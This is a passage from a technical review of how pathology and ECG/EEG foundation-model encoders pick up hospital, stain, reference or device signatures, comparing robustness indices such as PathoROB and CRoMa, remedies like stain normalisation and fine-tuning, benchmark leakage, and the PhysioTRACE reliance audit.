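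*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) presents PathoROB, a public benchmark whose index has the same name but a different formula. The formula excludes neighbours that share both diagnosis and hospital with the patch, and those that share neither, because they cannot show whether diagnosis or hospital matters more. Let *SO* be the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and *OS* the number with another diagnosis from the same hospital, both summed over all patches. The index is *SO* / (*SO* + *OS*), which runs from 0 (hospital dominates) to 1 (diagnosis dominates).

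Suppose two encoders produce these invented counts for the 50 neighbours of one patch:

| Neighbours | Encoder P | Encoder Q |
|---|---|---|
| Same diagnosis, same hospital | 5 | 40 |
| Same diagnosis, other hospital (*SO*) | 10 | 2 |
| Other diagnosis, same hospital (*OS*) | 30 | 6 |
| Other diagnosis, other hospital | 5 | 2 |
| January 2025 index | 15/35 = 0.43 | 42/46 = 0.91 |
| PathoROB index | 10/40 = 0.25 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

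In both cases, three quarters of the informative neighbours match the hospital but not the diagnosis, so the PathoROB index is the same. The older index is much higher for Q because 40 neighbours count in both the numerator and the denominator, which pushes the ratio towards 1. For the same set of neighbours, the older index exceeds 1 exactly when the newer one exceeds 0.5, because both conditions mean that *SO* is larger than *OS*.

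However, chance does not always give an index of 0.5. One PathoROB collection has six kinds of oesophageal tissue from three sources, with equal numbers of each combination. For any patch, two of the combinations count towards *SO* and five towards *OS*, so neighbours picked at random would give an index of 2/7, or about 0.29.

### Disease against hospital

Before either index existed, *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) showed that hospitals are easy to decode from embeddings. The study used slides of one type of lung cancer from five sources, so the type of cancer could not reveal the source, and tested its probes on patients absent from training. For most of the encoders, a linear probe identified the correct source for more than 90% of patches, compared with about 20% for guessing.

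De Jong and colleagues then tested ten encoders on 2,000 patches. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow both scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon, which scored 0.84. A linear probe on Phikon-v2 identified the hospital with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer with 83.0%.

They also examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, using only breast and colon cancer because all five hospitals had supplied both. When the classifier chose the wrong cancer, they checked which hospitals the neighbours that voted for it came from. If hospitals had no influence, about a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy because it links the hospital to specific errors.

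PathoROB extended the comparison to 20 encoders and about 100,000 patches, covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. None of the encoders was free of the problem, and probes could identify the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and encoders trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where much of the work was done, adds that encoders trained on images together with text reports were also among the best.

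Filiot and colleagues more recently measured ten encoders in their original form. GenBio-PathFM ranked first, with an average index of 0.886 over three PathoROB collections. Virchow2 followed at 0.858, while Phikon and Phikon-v2 were last at 0.476 and 0.469. Fine-tuned versions of several encoders now score above 0.9. BIFOLD also places *Atlas 2*, released in January 2026, near the top, although its developer, Aignostics, helped create the benchmark.

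These averages combine collections with very different scores. Phikon-v2 scored 0.768 on oesophageal tissue and 0.619 on TCGA, but 0.019 on Camelyon, a set of lymph-node patches with and without breast-cancer metastases. Nearly all its informative neighbours on Camelyon matched the hospital but not the diagnosis.

Training on tissue images does not necessarily make an encoder better in this respect. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) included a version of DINOv2 trained only on everyday pictures. This model scored 0.561 on Camelyon, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders, although it was slightly worse than all of them at recognising tumours.

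Diagnostic accuracy does little to reveal the problem. In the same comparison, nearest-neighbour classifiers using CONCHv1.5 and Hibou-L both recognised tumours with 97.1% accuracy, but the encoders' robustness indices were 0.774 and 0.013. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* also simulated staining changes for 306 classifiers that predict a DNA-repair defect in tumours. The classifiers' AUROC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911 on the original slides, and the more accurate ones were not reliably more robust.

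### Tying the diagnosis to the hospital

In a 2024 study, Kömen and colleagues deliberately correlated hospital with diagnosis to find out whether a trained head would use the hospital signature. They trained linear heads to tell tumour from normal tissue in lymph-node patches from two Dutch hospitals, in Nijmegen and Utrecht. Every training set had 30,000 patches, split evenly between tumour and normal tissue and between the two hospitals. The sets differed only in how diagnosis was paired with hospital. Tumours made up 50%, 67%, 83% or 100% of the Nijmegen patches, while their share of the Utrecht patches fell from 50% to 0%. In the test set, the normal tissue always came from Nijmegen and the tumours from Utrecht, the reverse of the most extreme training set.

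Heads trained on the balanced set were more than 90% accurate. Accuracy was considerably lower when tumours made up 83% of the Nijmegen patches. When they made up 100%, it fell below the 50% expected from guessing, and below 20% for some encoders. The 83% result is more informative, because the heads relied on the shortcut even though one training patch in six contradicted it. At 100%, nothing in the training set distinguished the intended cue from the shortcut.

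PathoROB repeats this experiment with more hospitals and diagnoses, raising the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in steps from a Cramér's V of 0 to 1. Its main test set is balanced, so a head that uses only the hospital scores at chance rather than below it. BIFOLD describes a head that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the head associated with healthy tissue. Such an error could delay treatment, but the researchers found it by constructing a biased training set, so the example does not show how often such errors would occur in hospitals.

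Grisi and colleagues reran this test with 20 encoders. To compare losses fairly between encoders with different starting accuracies, they divided each loss by the starting accuracy above chance and averaged the result over all levels of correlation. In a task with two classes, a fall from 60% to 50% and a fall from 95% to 79.2% are both about 17% of the starting accuracy, but the first removes all of the accuracy above chance and the second removes only about a third of it.

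Heads on encoders with a higher robustness index lost less by this measure. The rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.92 across the three collections, so the index is a good predictor of how easily a head will learn the shortcut. It was less reliable for hospitals absent from training, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.84, because performance there also depends on how well the head generalizes to unfamiliar slides.

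The same team also used prostate biopsies from two centres to test four encoders that produce one embedding for a whole slide. The average loss ranged from 6.5% of the accuracy above chance for MOOZY to 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. The hospital signature was still almost perfectly decodable from all four, so combining many patches into one embedding had not removed it.

### What neighbour counts miss

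The PathoROB index can leave out most of the patches in a collection. On Camelyon it uses 11 neighbours per patch, the median across encoders of the number that gave the best tumour classification. Between 86% and 93% of those neighbours shared both the patch's diagnosis and its hospital, so the index excluded them. A patch with no informative neighbour among its 11 had no effect on the index. Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of patches contributed, depending on the encoder, so encoders were scored on different patches. The nearest informative neighbour typically ranked about 149th out of 20,400.

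Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), searches as far as necessary. For each patch, it finds the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis from another hospital and the five nearest with another diagnosis from the same hospital. If *d*<sub>SO</sub> and *d*<sub>OS</sub> are the average distances to these two groups, the margin is

(*d*<sub>OS</sub> − *d*<sub>SO</sub>) / (*d*<sub>OS</sub> + *d*<sub>SO</sub>).

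For example, if a patch's distance is 0.3 to the matching diagnosis and 0.2 to the matching hospital, the margin is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.5 = −0.2. A negative margin means the hospital has more influence than the disease on that patch's position.

Each patch has its own margin, so an auditor can count the patches at risk. On Camelyon, Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median margin, 0.20, but the share of patches with a margin of zero or below was 12.9% for Virchow2 and 22.5% for CONCH. For Hibou-L, it was 99.3%. For all 20 encoders, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin, even on the collections where the encoders did well overall.

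The simpler index is still adequate for ranking encoders. CRoMa put them in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95), as did a version of the index that gave closer neighbours more weight. On Camelyon, a nearest-neighbour probe that predicts the hospital also ranked encoders almost identically, with higher indices for encoders where the probe was less accurate (a correlation of −0.95). Some agreement is expected, because the probe and the index examine the same neighbours. A linear probe would have been less useful for ranking, since it can identify the hospital from nearly every encoder.

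*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) proposes a measure based on the silhouette, a standard score for how clearly groups separate. An embedding's usual silhouette is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to the others in its group and *b* is its average distance to those in the nearest other group. Here the groups are medical centres, so a lower score is better. But an encoder that failed to separate anything, even diagnoses, would also score low. The paper therefore reports classification accuracy too, and an auditor should do the same.

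All these measures require the hospital label, and none can separate the effect of the scanner from that of the stain using that label alone. The results also depend on which diagnostic labels are used. When Grisi and colleagues replaced "benign or cancer" with six grades of prostate cancer, the median margin was negative for all four whole-slide encoders, one of which had been clearly positive before. They had also enlarged the set of biopsies, so the finer grades may not fully explain the change. Still, an encoder that passes a test on tumour detection could fail on grading.

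### Recolouring slides and adjusting embeddings

The oldest remedy is stain normalisation, which recolours every patch to match a reference. Reinhard's method matches the average and spread of the colours, while Macenko's estimates the contribution of each dye before adjusting it. Kömen and colleagues tried both in 2024. Linear probes still identified the source with more than 80% accuracy on the lung slides and more than 97% on the lymph node slides for most encoders. Nearest-neighbour probes lost more accuracy, which suggests that recolouring removes the most prominent part of the signature and leaves subtler parts behind. Recolouring also helped heads trained on strongly correlated data, but heads trained on data where hospital and diagnosis were perfectly correlated still did worse than guessing.

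Recolouring cannot correct differences in sharpness, resolution or compression, and it may remove colours that help with diagnosis. Batch correction adjusts the embeddings instead. A simple version subtracts each hospital's average embedding, so that all hospitals have the same average. Like other forms of erasure, this can remove useful signal, such as diagnostic information when one hospital supplied mostly tumours. It also requires enough data from each new hospital to estimate its average. Combining stain normalisation with batch correction reduced the errors in PathoROB but did not eliminate them.

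### Retraining the encoder

Fine-tuning changes the encoder itself by continuing its training for a short time. In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues reported that fine-tuning improved the robustness index of all ten encoders they fine-tuned, raising the average from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, embeddings from one of them, Phikon-v2, grouped patches from five hospitals by hospital and not by diagnosis. Afterward, they grouped the patches by diagnosis, even though none of these hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning data.

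Four months later, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduced a second method, SPECTRA, and noted that the July paper did not describe its training method or data. SPECTRA uses a public dataset that shows the same 16,278 tissue locations under every combination of 13 staining procedures and seven scanners. It trains small additions to the encoder, less than 5% of the encoder's size, on a matching task. Given a patch under one combination of stain and scanner, the encoder must find the same location among 900 patches that all share another combination, so recognising the stain or scanner cannot help.

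The loss for one query, leaving aside some extra weights for similar tissue, is

−log [exp(*s*<sub>match</sub>/τ) / Σ exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>/τ)],

where *s* is the similarity between the query and a candidate, the sum runs over all 900 candidates, and τ is a constant, 0.07, that controls how heavily the closest wrong candidates count. The loss is small when the matching location is much more similar to the query than anything else.

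The table gives average robustness indices for encoders before and after fine-tuning. The original values come from the July study.

| Encoder | Original | July 2026 method | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 | 0.918 | not tested |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
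| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 | not tested |
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | not tested |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.836 |

SPECTRA used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so its gains on PathoROB somewhat overstate the improvement. That decision did not involve the 38 classification tasks on slides from another collection, CPTAC, and average AUROC on those tasks also rose for all seven encoders, by 0.009 to 0.038.

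Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance. This is true on average, but performance on diagnostic tasks improved by less than the 43% they advertise, which corresponds to the average fall in the encoders' summed positions on three leaderboards. On one of these, a set of 63 slide-level tasks, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Some encoders also got worse on particular tasks. H0-mini's accuracy with a linear head fell from 83.5 to 82.4 on a set of patch-classification tasks, and UNI2-h's AUROC for predicting whether a breast tumour carries the HER2 marker fell from 0.666 to 0.638.

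More troublingly, SPECTRA lowered scores on a classification set taken from TCGA in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. The fine-tuned encoders may have lost a hospital shortcut that had inflated the original scores, or useful biological information. SPECTRA's developers say their experiments cannot distinguish these explanations. A test on hospitals absent from the head's training data would help distinguish them, because a hospital shortcut should improve scores little there. The gains on CPTAC favour the first explanation, but they come from different tasks. The encoders' predicted probabilities also became less reliable in four of the seven cases, which matters if a hospital uses a fixed probability threshold to decide which patients need further tests.

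Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result with another fine-tuning method in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*. They combined small trainable additions with strong image alterations and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information.

### The same patients and hospitals in training and test data

Even with a robust encoder, test scores can be too high when slides from one patient appear in both the training and test data. Slides from different patients at the same hospital can have a similar effect because they share staining and scanning. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, looked for both kinds of overlap in data for models that answer written questions about slides. These models usually rely on a frozen encoder, so they can still use any hospital signature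 in its embeddings.

The audit compared eight training collections with four test sets, all drawn from TCGA. For each pair, it calculated the percentage of test patients and the percentage of the test set's TCGA source codes that also appeared in training. In WSI-Bench, a widely used benchmark, 83.1% of test patients also appeared in the benchmark's own training set. That training set also contained every test patient from another benchmark, WSI-VQA. WSI-VQA's own split kept training and test patients separate (0% overlap), so it could detect memorisation of patients, but it could not detect reliance on the hospital because every source code in the test set also occurred in training.

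To check whether the overlap was visible in embeddings, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of slides. With TITAN, a whole-slide encoder, the average similarity was 0.233 for slides with different source codes. It was 0.506 higher for different patients with the same code and 0.669 higher for slides from the same patient. The hospital cannot account for all of the increase between patients, because each code belongs to one type of cancer and slides that share a code therefore also share a disease. An audit by code can also miss overlap between hospitals, because one hospital has different codes for different cancers.

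Zhang and colleagues also report that a published model was more accurate on overlapping cases than on clean ones, and that the highest published scores tend to come from the benchmarks with the most overlap. The second observation is weaker evidence, since those benchmarks may be easier. They recommend removing shared patients and hospitals and testing on independently collected slides. Removing only the shared patients is feasible but can leave shared sources. One training collection, SlideInstruction+, shared no patients with any of the four test sets but still shared 10% to 11% of the source codes in three of them.

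## Heart and brain signals: testing whether a classifier relies on the recording setup

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest and limbs, and an electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's through electrodes on the scalp. Both measure voltage, which is a difference between two points, so every EEG electrode needs a reference. Common choices are the average of all electrodes, the electrode at the top of the head (Cz) and linked electrodes on the two ears. Changing the reference changes every waveform, although the brain activity stays the same. Amplifiers, filters and electrode positions also affect the recorded signal.

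The tissue-slide experiments showed that a head can learn to use such traces when the training data tie them to the diagnosis, but the researchers had skewed those data on purpose. Anyone using a head trained on ordinary clinical data needs to find out whether it relies on the recording setup, and whether a remedy would do more good than harm. PhysioTRACE, published by Mussabayeva and colleagues in September 2026, is a procedure for testing both on a linear head with a frozen encoder.

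### Decodable but unused

The past-tense experiment with sentence encoders showed that a probe cannot establish reliance. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows the same with an image classifier whose embeddings have 512 numbers. It adds to each embedding a code for the domain the picture came from and makes the head ignore the added numbers. A probe can then read the domain perfectly, but every prediction is unchanged. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), which concerns classifiers that infer the intentions of drones, states this possibility as a formal proposition.

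Something similar seems to happen in trained networks. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) examined a network that classifies fetal ultrasound images into four standard views. A probe on its frozen embeddings predicted the scanner with an AUROC of 0.914. The study measured the cosine similarity between the weights of the view classifier and those of the scanner probe, which is 1 if the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The similarity was consistently low, but it rose when the researchers discarded images until most of those left for each view came from a single scanner. Accuracy stayed about the same.

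However, low similarity between weights is weaker evidence than unchanged decisions. The numbers in an embedding are usually correlated, so a head can detect the scanner through numbers that the scanner probe gives little weight. PhysioTRACE avoids this problem by measuring how the head performs when the link between setup and diagnosis changes.

### Measuring what a probe can read

The procedure has four steps, called Recover, Stress, Intervene and Verify. Recover measures how decodable the setup is, using a score called linear provenance information (LPI). A linear probe gives each test record a probability for every possible setup. For each record, one divides the probability given to the correct setup by the share of training records with that setup, and takes the logarithm to base 2. LPI is the average over all *N* test records:

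LPI = (1/*N*) Σ log<sub>2</sub> [*q*(*u*<sub>i</sub> | *h*<sub>i</sub>) / *q*<sub>0</sub>(*u*<sub>i</sub>)]

Here *h*<sub>i</sub> is the embedding of record *i*, *u*<sub>i</sub> is its setup, *q* is the probe's probability and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the setup's share of the training data. LPI is measured in bits. With three equally common references, a probe that is always certain and right scores log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.585 bits. A probe that always gives the right reference a probability of two thirds scores 1 bit, and one that gives each reference a probability of one third scores 0. Unlike plain accuracy, LPI accounts for how common each setup is. A score of zero or below means only that this probe gained nothing from the embedding, and another kind of probe might do better.

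The margin of error depends on how many people the records came from. One of the EEG collections had 15,312 test trials from only four people. Mussabayeva and colleagues therefore resampled whole people to compute confidence intervals. Treating the trials as independent would have made the intervals 14 to 31 times narrower and would have suggested that 27 of 28 pairs of encoders differed in LPI, rather than the nine pairs that differed when people were resampled.

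### Reversing the link on the same records

Stress compares two heads trained on the same embeddings to test for reliance on the recording setup. The exposed head learns from data in which setup and diagnosis are linked. The control head learns from the same data, reweighted so that the two are independent. Neither head changes after training.

The test then gives each held-out record a weight, which is the desired share of records with its diagnosis *y* and setup *u*, divided by their actual share in the test data:

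*w* = π(*y*, *u*) / *p*(*y*, *u*)

In the introductory example, device A recorded 80 ill and 20 healthy patients, and device B recorded 20 ill and 80 healthy ones. To reverse the link between device and illness, healthy patients on A must count as four tenths of the total instead of one tenth, so each gets a weight of 4, while each ill patient on A gets a weight of 0.25. After weighting, half the patients are still ill, and each device still has half the patients. The recordings, embeddings and heads also stay the same, so only that link has changed.

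The test measures each head's AUROC with the link as it was in training (aligned), with no link (independent) and with the link reversed. Excess vulnerability, *G*, is the AUROC the exposed head loses between the aligned and reversed tests, minus the control head's loss:

*G* = [*A*<sub>aligned</sub>(exposed) − *A*<sub>reversed</sub>(exposed)] − [*A*<sub>aligned</sub>(control) − *A*<sub>reversed</sub>(control)]

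Subtracting the control's loss matters because reweighting gives some patients more influence, and some of those patients may be harder to diagnose. An auditor reports reliance if *G* reaches a minimum chosen in advance (0.01 in the ECG tests) and the lower end of its 95% interval is above zero.

### Removing part of the embedding

If there is reliance, the auditor uses Intervene to look for the part of the embedding responsible, using only training data. This is easier when every recording has a version for each setup. For each setup, the auditor averages the difference between each recording's embedding and that recording's mean embedding across all versions. With three setups, these average differences add up to zero, so they span at most two directions. This calculation does not use the diagnosis.

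Most collections contain only one version of each recording. In that case, the auditor subtracts from each embedding the average embedding of all patients with the same diagnosis, then trains a probe to distinguish the devices. The probe gives a single direction to remove. Without the subtraction, that direction would partly separate ill patients from healthy ones if one device were used mainly for ill patients.

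The removal works in whitened coordinates, in which the embedding's dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal spread. It centres the embedding, converts it to these coordinates, keeps only the part along the located directions, converts that part back and subtracts it from the original:

*T*(*h*) = *h* − *W*<sup>+</sup>*UU*<sup>T</sup>*W*(*h* − μ)

In the formula, μ is the average used for centring, *W* converts to whitened coordinates, *W*<sup>+</sup> converts back, and the columns of *U* are the located directions. The formula leaves everything outside those directions unchanged. Closed-form erasure methods such as LEACE are instead designed to remove all the information a linear probe could use to predict the variable.

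Verify accepts the removal only if it reduces *G* more than removing the same number of random directions does. The random removal is repeated ten times for each EEG encoder and 100 times for each ECG encoder. The comparison is fair because, in whitened coordinates, all sets with the same number of directions account for the same share of the variation in the training data. To limit the loss of accuracy, Verify also requires the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in AUROC to be no lower than a preset tolerance, −0.02 for EEG and −0.01 for ECG.

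The possible verdicts are no reliance, reliance with the remedy certified, and reliance with the remedy refused. The auditor also trains a new probe after the removal, but the probe's score does not affect the verdict.

### One brain recording with three references

The EEG test needed a shortcut known in advance. Mussabayeva and colleagues used recordings published in *The NMT Scalp EEG Dataset* (Khan, Ul Ain and colleagues, 2022). It contains 2,417 recordings from different patients at a military hospital in Rawalpindi, Pakistan, each labelled normal or abnormal by neurologists. The hospital had recorded them with the ears as the reference. Changing the reference only requires subtracting a different signal, so each recording could yield three versions, referenced to the average, to Cz and to the linked ears. The patient, the brain activity and the diagnosis are the same in all three.

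The researchers trained ten small encoders that produce embeddings of 128 numbers. Five learned only to classify recordings, and five also learned to reconstruct hidden parts of them. Each reference was used as the shortcut in turn. In the exposed head's training data, 60% of the abnormal examples had the shortcut reference. Because the design kept classes and references balanced, only about 7% of the normal examples had it. The test set had 185 recordings.

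The table shows averages for the five encoders that also learned reconstruction. The last column gives the share of recordings where the head's decision differed among the three versions.

| Head | Aligned AUROC | Independent AUROC | Reversed AUROC | Decisions that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 13.8% |
| Exposed | 0.836 | 0.732 | 0.611 | 44.5% |
| Exposed, random directions removed | 0.832 | 0.728 | 0.609 | 43.8% |
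| Exposed, located directions removed | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 15.3% |

*G* was 0.22 for these encoders and 0.20 for those trained only to classify. For the encoders trained only to classify, the shares of differing decisions were 38.5% and 9.8%. While the link held, the exposed head had an AUROC 0.06 higher than the control's, so it would have looked better in a test on data from the same source.

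Recording 513, which is normal, shows the effect on a single patient. With the average reference as the shortcut, one exposed head gave a probability of an abnormal recording of 0.76 for the average version, 0.14 for the Cz version and 0.19 for the linked-ear version. The control head's probabilities were between 0.32 and 0.36. After the removal, the exposed head's probabilities were between 0.32 and 0.42, so it classified all three versions as normal.

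For this encoder, the removal took out two of 96 usable directions. Across the five encoders trained with reconstruction, a new probe identified the reference with 92% accuracy before the removal and 36% after it, compared with 33% for guessing. The AUROC of ordinary heads, trained and tested on a single reference, changed by less than 0.002. The head had relied on a part of the embedding that contributed nothing measurable to ordinary diagnosis. Both types of encoder passed every check, and the remedy was certified for both.

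This is strong evidence that the procedure can find a shortcut and remove it, because the researchers knew the right answer. It does not show how often heads trained on clinical data have such a shortcut. The encoders were also small and shared a single design. The encoders trained with reconstruction had the higher *G*, but for one of the five pairs the researchers selected very different settings for the heads, so the reconstruction training may not be the cause of the difference.

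### Two ECG devices and three verdicts

Clinical data rarely include several versions of one recording, so Mussabayeva and colleagues ran a more realistic test on the public PTB-XL collection. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes its 21,837 ten-second ECGs, which were recorded from 18,885 patients between 1989 and 1996 at 51 sites with 11 types of device.

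The audit used 8,888 ECGs from the two most common devices at one site. Of the ECGs from one device, 82% were normal, compared with 29% from the other, so the odds of a normal ECG were about 11 times as high. The exposed head learned from this natural link between device and diagnosis. No patient appeared in both training and test data. The audit covered two published encoders: ECGFounder, which processes all 12 leads (channels) of a standard ECG, and CLEF-Small, which uses one. The researchers also tested ECGFounder on a pair of devices at another site, where device and diagnosis were almost unrelated.

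| | ECGFounder | ECGFounder, weakly linked devices | CLEF-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G* | 0.023 | 0.00007 | 0.060 |
| *G* after removal | 0.002 | not tested | 0.022 |
| Change in task AUROC | −0.004 | not tested | −0.039 |
| Verdict | reliance, remedy certified | no reliance | reliance, remedy refused |

With ECGFounder, the exposed head's AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.878 when the link was reversed, and the control's fell from 0.936 to 0.895. Removing one direction reduced *G* by 91%, more than any of the 100 random removals. Before the removal, a probe could tell the devices apart among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.96. A new probe scored 0.59 afterward, so the device was still slightly decodable even though the head had nearly stopped relying on it.

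The removal also eliminated the control head's loss, leaving its AUROC at 0.910 in the aligned test and 0.913 in the reversed one, so the control must have been using the same direction to some extent. Because *G* subtracts the control's loss, it measures the reliance that the link in the training data added, which can be less than the head's total reliance on the device.

For the weakly linked pair, the odds ratio between device and diagnosis was 1.04, where 1 means no link. Even when the researchers applied a reversal as strong as the one for the main pair, *G* was still practically zero. This shows that reweighting alone does not produce a false alarm. It also fits Klein's finding that reliance comes from the readout's training data, which held for both biographies and sentiment in product reviews. Words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative reviews. When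 Klein selected training reviews so that 90% of them followed an artificial link between these words and sentiment, adding or removing a first-person reference typically shifted the score by 12% to 17% of the distance between positive and negative reviews. Most of this systematic shift disappeared when the training data contained no such link.

CLEF-Small had a higher *G* than ECGFounder even though the device was harder to decode from its embeddings (an AUROC of 0.90). Ranking the two encoders by decodability would have put them in the wrong order of risk. Removing one direction reduced *G* by 63%, again more than any random removal, but it lowered task AUROC by 0.039, almost four times the tolerance. Both heads then performed better with the link reversed than with it intact, and the exposed head's AUROC rose from 0.805 to 0.847. The direction evidently carried information about illness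 as well as the device.

Retraining the head may work better in such a case. When device and diagnosis were independent, CLEF-Small's control head had an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.845 for the exposed head and 0.828 for the exposed head after removal. The control still lost 0.053 when the link was reversed, so reweighting the training data is only a partial remedy, but it does not remove the signs of illness. Klein found another option that takes little compute: train several readouts and choose the one that performs best on examples where the target and the nuisance variable disagree. Wherever the usual choice was sensitive to the nuisance variable, this reduced the sensitivity by 0.02 to 0.15 of the distance between the classes. AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average.

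### Device, patients, date and label

The ECG test cannot show that the reliance is on the hardware. A head that received only the patient's age, sex and year of recording had a *G* of 0.061, about the same as CLEF-Small's and well above ECGFounder's. The devices evidently recorded different patients at different times, and a head could exploit those differences without detecting anything about the hardware.

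To reduce the effect of date, the researchers repeated the audit on ECGs from the years the two devices had in common. *G* fell to 0.014 for ECGFounder and 0.050 for CLEF-Small, both still above the minimum for reliance. Matching by year is imprecise in this collection because Wagner and colleagues had shifted each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy.

The device may have influenced the diagnosis label as well as the waveform. According to Wagner and colleagues, software in the ECG devices wrote the initial report for 31.2% of the recordings, and such reports became more common towards the end of the period. When Mussabayeva and colleagues kept only the ECGs that a person had certainly checked, *G* dropped to 0.002 for ECGFounder and 0.006 for CLEF-Small, both below the 0.01 minimum. This is weak evidence, because only 3,147 ECGs remained and one combination of device and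 diagnosis had as few as seven in a test set, but part of the measured reliance may have come from automatic labelling. These data cannot show how much comes from the hardware alone, which a hospital about to replace a machine would want to know.

The procedure also requires a record of the setup, because an auditor cannot reverse the link between the diagnosis and a filter setting that nobody wrote down. The test data must include every combination of setup and diagnosis that the reversed test needs. Even then, large weights make the result less certain. In the ECG audit, the test sets averaged nearly 1,800 recordings, but in the worst case the weighted set was only as informative as 756 equally weighted recordings.

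All the heads and probes were linear, so a certified removal may not hold for a nonlinear head. The researchers tested only classification, so forecasting and regression would need their own versions of the reversal.

### Why decodability and transfer disagreed

Researchers often judge the risk from recording conditions by two simpler measurements, a probe's score and a transfer test, which trains a head on data from one source and tests it on another. Mussabayeva and colleagues checked whether either measurement predicts the other. They compared eight EEG encoders on three collections of recordings of the P300, a brain response that some spelling devices detect. One collection came from patients with the nerve disease ALS, and the other two came from healthy people, some of whom took part in both. For ECG, they compared seven encoders across three groups of sites in PTB-XL. The table shows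 four encoders for each signal.

| Data | Encoder | LPI (bits) | AUROC, same source | AUROC, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | trained to classify only | 0.485 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
| EEG | trained to fill in hidden parts | 0.917 | 0.693 | 0.628 |
| EEG | CBraMod | 0.966 | 0.603 | 0.547 |
| EEG | BIOT | 0.409 | 0.532 | 0.522 |
| ECG | trained to classify only | 0.034 | 0.898 | 0.894 |
| ECG | trained to fill in hidden parts | 0.007 | 0.720 | 0.706 |
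| ECG | ECGFounder | 0.284 | 0.872 | 0.859 |
| ECG | MERL | 0.342 | 0.892 | 0.874 |

For EEG, the two encoders that revealed most about the source transferred badly. For ECG, the encoder that revealed least transferred worst, and MERL, which revealed most, transferred well. Mussabayeva and colleagues describe this as a relation that changes sign. That may be too strong, because the rank correlations calculated from their full tables are only about −0.3 for the eight EEG encoders and 0.1 for the seven ECG encoders. With so few encoders, both are compatible with no relation. In either case, how well an encoder transfers can't be inferred from how much it reveals about the source, or the reverse.

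Much of the disagreement arises because a transfer score depends heavily on how well the encoder does the task anywhere. The ECG encoder trained to fill in hidden parts lost only 0.014 between sites, less than MERL did, but it had the lowest transfer score because it also had the lowest score at its own site. BIOT was barely better than chance on EEG even without a change of source, so recording conditions explain little of its poor transfer.

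A transfer test of this kind is also badly suited to finding shortcuts. If all the training data come from one site, the site is the same for every patient, so the head cannot learn to use it to predict the diagnosis. Many heads in use are trained on data from several sites and can learn this shortcut. In the EEG test with three references, removing the directions that the exposed heads relied on changed the average transfer score by only 0.0005 for the encoders trained with reconstruction.

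LPI has a different weakness because the label "source" can cover many things. The P300 collections differed not only in recording but also in the spelling task and between patients and healthy people, and the ECG sites differed in period and routine. A high LPI may therefore reflect who took part more than how the signal was recorded. A third comparison, of three encoders on sleep recordings, changed only the reference. CBraMod had the most decodable reference and the weakest transfer, but LaBraM had the least decodable reference and only the second-best transfer.

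Comparing embeddings directly does not show whether a classifier relies on the recording setup either. In *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models*, Steglich, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues (2026) trained heads on EEG embeddings computed from one set of electrodes and tested them on embeddings computed from fewer. CBraMod's embeddings changed the most. With the fewest electrodes, their cosine similarity to the originals was about 0.5, compared with about 0.75 for the other encoders, yet CBraMod's heads lost little accuracy. LUNA's embeddings changed less, but its heads lost more accuracy.

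The same study tested two ways of combining the output of one encoder, REVE, into an embedding. Averaging the output within ten regions of the head kept the losses small, while a learned summary of all electrodes led to the largest losses of any arrangement. Steglich and colleagues note that regional averages are stable partly by design, since each position in the embedding always refers to the same part of the head. An audit of the encoder alone would have missed this difference, so audits should also cover every step from the encoder's output to the decision.

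### Less leakage without less bias

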